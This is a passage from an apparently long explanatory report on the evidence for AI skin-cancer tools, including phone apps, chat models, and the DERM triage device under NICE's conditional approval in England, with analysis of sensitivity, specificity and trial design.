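An invented example shows how experts can be better at naming lesions while a network is better at the simpler task of telling benign from malignant. Suppose an expert and a network judge the same 100 lesions. The expert names 74 correctly, but 16 of the 26 errors confuse a benign growth with a cancer, mostly because the expert chooses the cancer when in doubt. The network names 72 correctly, but only 10 of its 28 errors are of this kind. The rest confuse one benign growth with another, or one cancer with another. The network therefore correctly classifies 90 lesions as benign or malignant, compared with the expert's 84.

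McNulty's explanation is that physicians accepted false alarms to miss fewer cancers. This fits the experts, who had the highest sensitivity, but not the average physician. The average physician's balanced accuracy of 0.65 and specificity of 65% imply a sensitivity of about 65%, compared with about 70% for PanDerm. The average physician therefore raised more false alarms than PanDerm and missed slightly more cancers. Half of the physicians were 33 or younger, so this average mostly describes doctors early in their careers.

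### What the Australian figures measure

In September 2026 an Australian study seemed to put dermatologists much further ahead. Charles Sturt University's *AI no match for skin cancer specialists in detecting melanomas* (2026) reports that dermatologists correctly identified almost 97% of melanomas and an AI system about 81%. These figures are sensitivities, not overall accuracies, and calling every lesion a melanoma would give a sensitivity of 100%. The announcement gives no specificity for either the dermatologists or the AI system.

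The study was also retrospective. The researchers examined two years of assessments, covering 332 patients and 490 lesions, at a dermatology practice in Port Macquarie where one of them works. The AI was part of a system that photographs the whole body and gives each lesion a risk score. The AI's sensitivity therefore depends on the cut-off the researchers chose for counting a lesion as suspicious. A lower cut-off would have caught more melanomas but raised more false alarms.

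Much of the gap could arise because dermatologists choose which lesions a pathologist examines. Suppose 100 patients each have a melanoma, and a dermatologist and a network would each recognise 80 of them, with unrelated errors. The dermatologist biopsies the 80 that look suspicious, and the other 20 never get a pathologist's diagnosis. Of the 80 confirmed melanomas, the dermatologist recognised all 80 and the network 64. Their measured sensitivities are therefore 100% and 80%, although both would recognise 80 of the original 100 melanomas.

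The reported 97% and 81% are close to that pattern. The dermatologists may still have had a real advantage, and some of the lesions may have reached the pathologist for other reasons. To measure the advantage, the researchers would need data on melanomas that the dermatologists left in place, for example from later visits or a cancer registry. Charles Sturt University concludes that the system should support specialists, not replace them. That advice is sensible regardless of the size of the gap.

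### From suspicious lesions to screening

Screening would mean examining every lesion on people who may have no reason for concern. *Automated triage of skin lesions with 3D body imaging* notes that tests on images chosen by clinicians do not reproduce this task. The proportion of cancers is very different. Melanomas made up 42% of the lesions in the German test and 16% in PROVE-AI, but only 0.3% of the lesions in Menzies's management trial were malignant, even though the patients were at high risk.

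The table applies several specificities to the 5,678 harmless lesions on those 66 patients.

| Specificity | False alarms | False alarms per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 37.4% (ADAE in PROVE-AI) | 3,554 | 54 |
| 67.3% (ADAE in Germany) | 1,857 | 28 |
| 94% (PanDerm on stored cases) | 341 | 5 |
| 99% | 57 | 1 |

Even at 99% specificity, there would be about three false alarms for every malignant lesion on these patients, and at the specificity ADAE had in Germany, there would be more than 100.

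ADAE would probably do better than the first two rows suggest, because most moles on a patient's back look plainly harmless. Its AUC in the 2020 contest was much higher when the test included unbiopsied lesions. But the clinic studies included almost no such moles, so they can't be used to estimate how much better it would do.

A network's sensitivity in screening could be worse than reported, because every melanoma in PROVE-AI and the German study had already looked suspicious to a doctor. Screening is most valuable for the melanomas that doctors overlook, and a network may miss the same ones. Marchetti, Nazir and colleagues warn in *3D Whole-body skin imaging for automated melanoma detection* (2023) that relying on lesions of clinical interest may lead to missed melanomas.

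A test limited to lesions that doctors are already removing also can't measure how many extra operations false alarms cause. In the Australian SMARTI trial, doctors had recommended leaving or monitoring seven harmless lesions, but the patients chose a biopsy after the AI classed them as uncertain or malignant, according to the limbic. Examining more skin can also lead to extra operations, even without a classifier. The Medical Republic's *Total body photography for melanoma doesn't hit the spot* reports that only 4% of the more than 1,500 lesions removed in a trial of whole-body photography were melanomas.

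Menzies's management trial comes closest of these studies to testing screening, because it included the lesions that doctors would leave alone. But it had only 18 malignant lesions. If a network caught 16 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 67% to 97%. A trial with the same proportion of cancers would need about 350 high-risk patients and 30,000 lesions to include 95 malignant lesions, the number of melanomas in PROVE-AI. It would need many more of both if the patients were at ordinary risk.

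Even an accurate screening network might not improve patients' health, because screening can lead to overdiagnosis. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* gives this as an argument against melanoma screening. About half of the melanomas in PROVE-AI were confined to the top layer of the skin. Only a trial that follows screened and unscreened people could show whether finding more of these melanomas helps patients.

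## From 2020: phone apps, licensed products and the evidence asked of them

People can screen their own skin with a phone app sold for the purpose or by showing a photograph to a general chat model, without a doctor choosing which moles to check. In England, hospitals use a licensed product called DERM on lesions that family doctors have referred as possible cancers, and it can clear a patient without a dermatologist seeing the image. Of these, DERM has by far the most evidence, but much of it comes from the manufacturer.

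### Apps for the public

In a 2020 *BMJ* review of published tests of skin-cancer apps, Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues found nine studies of six apps, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (2020). Two of the apps, SkinScan and SkinVision, had the CE mark, which allows a medical device to be sold in Europe.

DocWire News' *AI-Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Moles Are Missing Skin Cancer Diagnoses* reports results for SkinScan and SkinVision. In its only study, SkinScan classed all 15 lesions as harmless, including 5 melanomas. With so few melanomas, its true sensitivity could still have been as high as about 50%. SkinVision did better, with a sensitivity of 80% (63% to 92%) and a specificity of 78% in two studies covering 252 lesions, 61 of them malignant or precancerous.

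Even SkinVision's figures probably overstate the app's accuracy at home, because clinicians had chosen the lesions and taken the pictures. Cancer would also be much rarer among the lesions users check themselves. Among 1,000 lesions with 10 cancers, an app this accurate would find 8 of the cancers and raise about 218 false alarms. The people with the other two cancers might put off seeing a doctor.

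Freeman and colleagues concluded that the CE process did not protect the public adequately. Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* explains that the apps counted as class 1 devices, the European category that also covers plasters and reading glasses. US regulators had not approved any such app at that time.

The newest test suggests that the apps on sale still perform poorly. In November 2026, researchers at Northwestern University reported testing ten apps on nearly 200 patients with biopsy results. No app met both of the study's accuracy benchmarks, and one detected no melanomas. Гоменюк (2026), in *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, describes both sensitivity and specificity as low, so developers could not fix these apps just by lowering the threshold. Reports such as ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app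 use* (2026) brought the study to the general public within days.

### General chat models

Chat models can classify photographs even though they weren't built for dermatology. In October 2026, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) compares them with Inception v3, the 2015 Google network that Esteva's group had retrained for its 2017 study.

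Lynch drew 200 lesions with biopsy results from MILK10k, a public collection with a close-up and a dermoscopic image of each lesion. The chat models received only these two images for each lesion. Lynch asked them to give the most likely of six diagnoses, a second choice and a level of confidence, and to say whether the patient could safely go home without treatment or follow-up. The network had to choose from the same six diagnoses.

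| Correct first diagnosis | Lesions | Inception v3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| Actinic keratosis (precancerous) | 20 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Mole | 50 | 37 | 16 | 33 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (harmless) | 50 | 26 | 13 | 6 |
| **All** | **200** | **125** | **84** | **85** |

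The network's lead of 40 lesions out of 200 is too large to be due to chance, but its leads on melanoma alone are small enough that they could be. Most of its advantage came from harmless lesions.

The network also had the advantage of training on similar cases and on images from similar cameras, while the chat models received no examples. Lynch had fine-tuned it on 68,011 images from the archive of ISIC, which also released MILK10k. Lynch removed the test lesions and all other pictures of the same patients from the training data, so the network could not have memorised the answers. Networks of this generation have often lost accuracy on photographs from other sources, and this test does not show whether the chat models would lose as much.

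Recognising that a lesion needs treatment matters more than naming it correctly, and the ranking of the two models is less clear by that measure. The network misclassified 17 melanomas, 14 of them as a mole or a seborrhoeic keratosis. GPT-6 Astra misclassified 22, but 14 of those as basal cell carcinoma, which would still have led a doctor to act. A doctor relying only on the first diagnosis would have sent home 14 patients with melanoma using the network and at most 8 using GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Astra's readiness to diagnose basal cell carcinoma also produced false alarms, since it gave that diagnosis 75 times and only 25 lesions were basal cell carcinomas.

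Both chat models called an invasive melanoma on a patient's ear a harmless seborrhoeic keratosis and said the patient could go home. The test was run by one author with one set of images and one prompt, but it is a good reason not to rely on a chat model for reassurance about a mole.

### How DERM works in England

The London company Skin Analytics makes DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy). When a family doctor suspects skin cancer, the patient joins an urgent pathway that should confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days. At an imaging clinic, a photographer or healthcare assistant takes pictures of the lesion through a dermoscopic lens attached to a phone.

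DERM then gives the lesion one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, one of two precancerous conditions, atypical mole or benign. It reports the most serious label whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if another diagnosis is more likely. If DERM labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with advice on what changes to watch for. Otherwise an NHS dermatologist reviews the case.

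About a quarter of the lesions on the pathway are unsuitable for DERM and go to a dermatologist. DERM does not assess lesions that are under hair, tattoos or nails, on the palms or soles, or too large for the lens.

### Accuracy in routine use

The first large set of results came from a group that included Skin Analytics staff. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covered 14,500 cases at NHS trusts in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. The company replaced the first version of DERM (A) with a second (B) in April 2022.

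Among lesions with a confirmed outcome, version A labelled 871 of 902 cancers as cancer, and version B labelled 246 of 248. Version B labelled the other two as precancerous, so those patients still saw a specialist. It labelled 70% to 73% of benign lesions as benign, compared with 41% to 49% for version A.

A dermatologist working for the company checked every case that DERM marked for discharge and overturned 36% to 49% of these decisions, depending on the version and the trust. Hospital doctors later found 12 cancers among the 583 discharges overturned under version A, and none among the 734 under version B. Thomas and colleagues concluded that there was enough evidence to remove the second reader.

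Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) disagreed in a commentary with the same title. DERM had assessed only 75% of the 14,500 cases, and the article did not break down the reasons for excluding the rest. The share of patients with a recorded cancer fell when version B came into use, from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. Anderson and colleagues suspected that many later patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result.

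If the true cancer rate had stayed the same, about 460 cancers were missing from the later records. Most would probably have been cancers that DERM had flagged, so their absence would not have made it look better. Missing results among the overturned discharges could have. About 2% of the overturned discharges under version A turned out to be cancer. At the same rate, there would have been about 15 cancers under version B, but Thomas and colleagues found none. Version B may have been better, or the results may not have come back yet.

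In their *Response*, Thomas and colleagues partly accepted the point about missing outcomes but argued that it did not substantially undermine their results. They added that DERM still met its sensitivity targets in newer data on about 30,000 lesions from 11 NHS sites.

Clinicians from the NHS and the University of Manchester later published their own figures for the first 1,230 lesions that DERM handled at their trust, from November 2024 (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*). Among the lesions that doctors biopsied, DERM's sensitivity for cancer was 95.3% and its specificity was 21%. The dermatologists' first diagnoses had a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 61%, but this sample included only lesions that the dermatologists had found suspicious enough to biopsy.

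DERM's sensitivity corresponds to detecting about 141 of 148 cancers. Of the other seven, it labelled three as actinic keratosis, and those patients still saw a dermatologist. It labelled the remaining four as benign, and those patients would have gone home if no human had checked. If DERM is judged only on deciding who can go home, just those four count as misses and its sensitivity is about 97%, close to the company's own figures.

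DERM identified the exact diagnosis in only 28.6% of the biopsied lesions, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists, largely because DERM reports the most serious possibility. Earnshaw and colleagues worry that seeing "melanoma" on the referral may sway a dermatologist, and suggest that DERM report only whether a lesion looks malignant, premalignant or benign.

They object mainly to removing the human check. DERM had marked 311 cases as benign. The reviewing dermatologist sent 80 of those patients to a clinic, where doctors found four cancers (one squamous cell and three basal cell carcinomas). These were 1.3% of the cases DERM would have discharged, although with so few cancers the true share could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.3%. Some of the 231 patients whom both DERM and the reviewer cleared may also have had cancer.

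The company quotes a better figure from its monitoring, which shows that DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out cancer, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026). The figure is high partly because only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so clearing patients at random would be right 94% of the time. Among 1,000 referrals with 60 cancers, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 42% would mean that DERM cleared about 397 patients, of whom about 2 had cancer. It would be right about 99.5% of the time when it ruled out cancer, but would still send more than half of the healthy patients on to a dermatologist.

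Dermatologists miss cancers too. Stanciuc also cites a 2024 report for NHS England in which dermatologists who ruled out melanoma face to face were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for DERM at a similar rate of disease.

### NICE's conditional approval

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and tests to use. In August 2024, NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) proposed more research on DERM and Moleanalyzer Pro before the NHS used either for this purpose. The final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), instead allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. NICE dropped Moleanalyzer Pro from the assessment because its maker intends it to inform biopsy decisions, not to sort referrals.

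The committee compared DERM with dermatologists who assess photographs remotely, known as teledermatology, and with dermatologists who see the patient.

| | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Teledermatology, same study | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| Face-to-face dermatologist, same study | 93.8% | 77.4% |

The first pair comes from Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*. The percentages are consistent with detecting 63 and 65 of 67 cancers, a difference of two. The committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. That is a fair reading, but a study with so few cancers could easily miss a real difference, and neither study tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equivalent.

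The approval requires a health professional to review DERM's result for people with black or brown skin, and services to monitor its accuracy. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company does not collect the evidence. The requirement for review reflects how little data there is on these patients. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, DERM missed no cancers among patients with the two darkest skin types, but of their 94 lesions with a final diagnosis, only one was cancerous and two were precancerous. DERM also excludes the palms, soles and nails, where people with dark skin are most likely to develop melanoma.

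NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) accepts studies that compare hospitals using DERM with similar hospitals that don't, or that compare a hospital before and after it starts using DERM. According to the plan's update notes, NICE decided in March 2026 that comparing DERM's accuracy with teledermatology's was no longer essential, though evidence on workload and on accuracy in darker skin still is. NICE considered the existing indirect evidence on accuracy good, but DERM could now gain full approval without a direct comparison large enough to show whether it misses more cancers than teledermatology.

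As of December 2026, the conditional approval remains in place and use is growing quickly. DERM was already in use at 25 NHS trusts in England when the 18 trusts in the South East region began a rollout in the autumn that covers another 9 million people. According to Stanciuc, the company has so far checked more than 250,000 patients and detected more than 25,000 cancers.

### What regulators require

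NICE approval is separate from permission to sell. DERM began as a class I device in Europe, the same low-risk category as the apps in Freeman's review. In 2022 it gained a class IIa certificate in the UK, and it now has a European certificate for class III, the highest class. For class III, an independent body assesses the manufacturer's evidence and continues to review its safety reports. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes the certificate as permission for DERM to make decisions on skin cancer without a clinician's oversight.

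In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced the certification of DERM Zero, which works from a standard smartphone. The results above come from dermoscopic images, so they do not show how accurate the new product is. In the United States, regulators cleared DermaSensor in 2024 for doctors who are not skin specialists. It measures how a lesion scatters light rather than analysing photographs.

British and US regulators require manufacturers to monitor a device after it goes on sale and to report certain incidents. Thomas and colleagues point out that the regulators do not specify which data to collect, how often, or how to analyse them. European rules require clinical evidence for a class III device but not a randomised trial, so a manufacturer can meet them with accuracy studies, without showing that the device improves outcomes for patients.

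Researchers have written their own standards for studies of medical AI:

| Standard | Used for | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting studies of prediction models | Where the data came from, how the developers built the model and handled missing values, how well it performed, and whether it was fair to different groups |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging such studies | Whether the choice of patients, predictors, outcome or analysis could have distorted the results, and whether they apply to the intended use |
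| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy | Who entered and left the study, what the reference standard was, and which software version, threshold and data the researchers used |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting early use in patients | Who used the system, how often they followed it, what errors and harms occurred, and what changed during the study |

None of these sets a minimum accuracy, and a study can report every item and still describe a poor product. They are useful because they expose gaps. Anderson and colleagues cited the older STARD list, from 2015, when they objected to the unexplained quarter of cases. ELSO is adding ECMO PAL VV to its hospital reports, but a PROBAST+AI assessment would raise doubts about the use of outcomes to fill in the model's missing lactate values. DECIDE-AI covers how people respond to a system's output, which for DERM includes how often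 reviewers overturn a discharge and why.

### Early use or trials first

The case for using DERM now is that dermatology services are struggling to meet demand. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports more than 650,000 urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24, and 120,000 of those patients waited more than 28 days to have cancer confirmed or ruled out. NICE cites a 2021 report of 159 full-time vacancies for consultant dermatologists, in a service with only 659 in post. Delays also harm people outside the urgent queue. About a quarter of melanomas are found in routine referrals and follow-up appointments, and patients with severe psoriasis wait behind people with harmless moles.

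DERM will shorten these waits only if it saves dermatologists' time overall, which is uncertain. An analysis for NICE suggested that it could halve the number of eligible lesions that reach a dermatologist on the urgent pathway. But some discharged patients have other skin conditions that need treatment, and they may move to the routine queue. DERM also cleared far fewer harmless lesions than face-to-face dermatologists in the study that compared them.

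Supporters also argue that routine use produces evidence faster than a trial. It has produced more data, but of the 85,955 lesions in the company's figures to November 2023, only 27,747 had the outcomes and recent software version needed to calculate sensitivity.

Cancers missed in patients who have been sent home are the hardest outcome to collect. Suppose DERM misses 6 of 60 cancers, and only one of those six patients returns to the same clinic before the researchers count. They will record 55 cancers, 54 of them detected, and calculate a sensitivity of 98% when the true figure is 90%. Thomas and colleagues searched for patients who came back to the same service, but this would not find someone who went to a different hospital or returned two years later.

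The second reader is currently the best safeguard against this, because a dermatologist who disagrees with a discharge can expose a missed cancer within weeks. That is how the four cancers in Manchester came to light. NHS England suggests that hospitals start with a second reader and move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they are running DERM. However, removing the second reader also removes the quickest way to find out whether that confidence is justified.

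Skin Analytics estimates that using DERM autonomously, without the reader, saves about £60,000 and time equivalent to 900 dermatologist appointments for every 10,000 urgent referrals. If DERM discharges 3,000 of those patients, the reader would have about 39 cancers to catch at Manchester's rate, or about 15 at the company's. For each cancer caught, keeping the reader would cost about £1,500 to £4,000 and take the time of 23 to 60 appointments. That is reasonable for a melanoma, but less clearly so for a small basal cell carcinoma, which usually grows slowly and which a doctor may well find later.

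A trial would be more practical than the argument about delay suggests. Researchers would need about 750 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 97% and 94%. Cancer is usually found in 6% of referrals, so the trial would need about 25,000 referrals in total, roughly two weeks' worth for the whole country. Following everyone long enough for missed cancers to surface would take longer. England's cancer registry could provide much of the follow-up data, whichever hospital made the diagnosis, and NICE's plan already names it as a possible source. Researchers could also use the registry to check the patients DERM has discharged so far, even without a trial.

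Hospitals are making commitments that will outlast NICE's three-year trial period, which ends in May 2028. The South East rollout, for example, runs for three years from autumn 2026. NICE advised services to allow for a change in its recommendations when they negotiate contracts. In its ten-year health plan, as quoted by Skin Analytics, the government expects AI triage to be standard in dermatology by 2028 to 2029, "subject to NICE approval".
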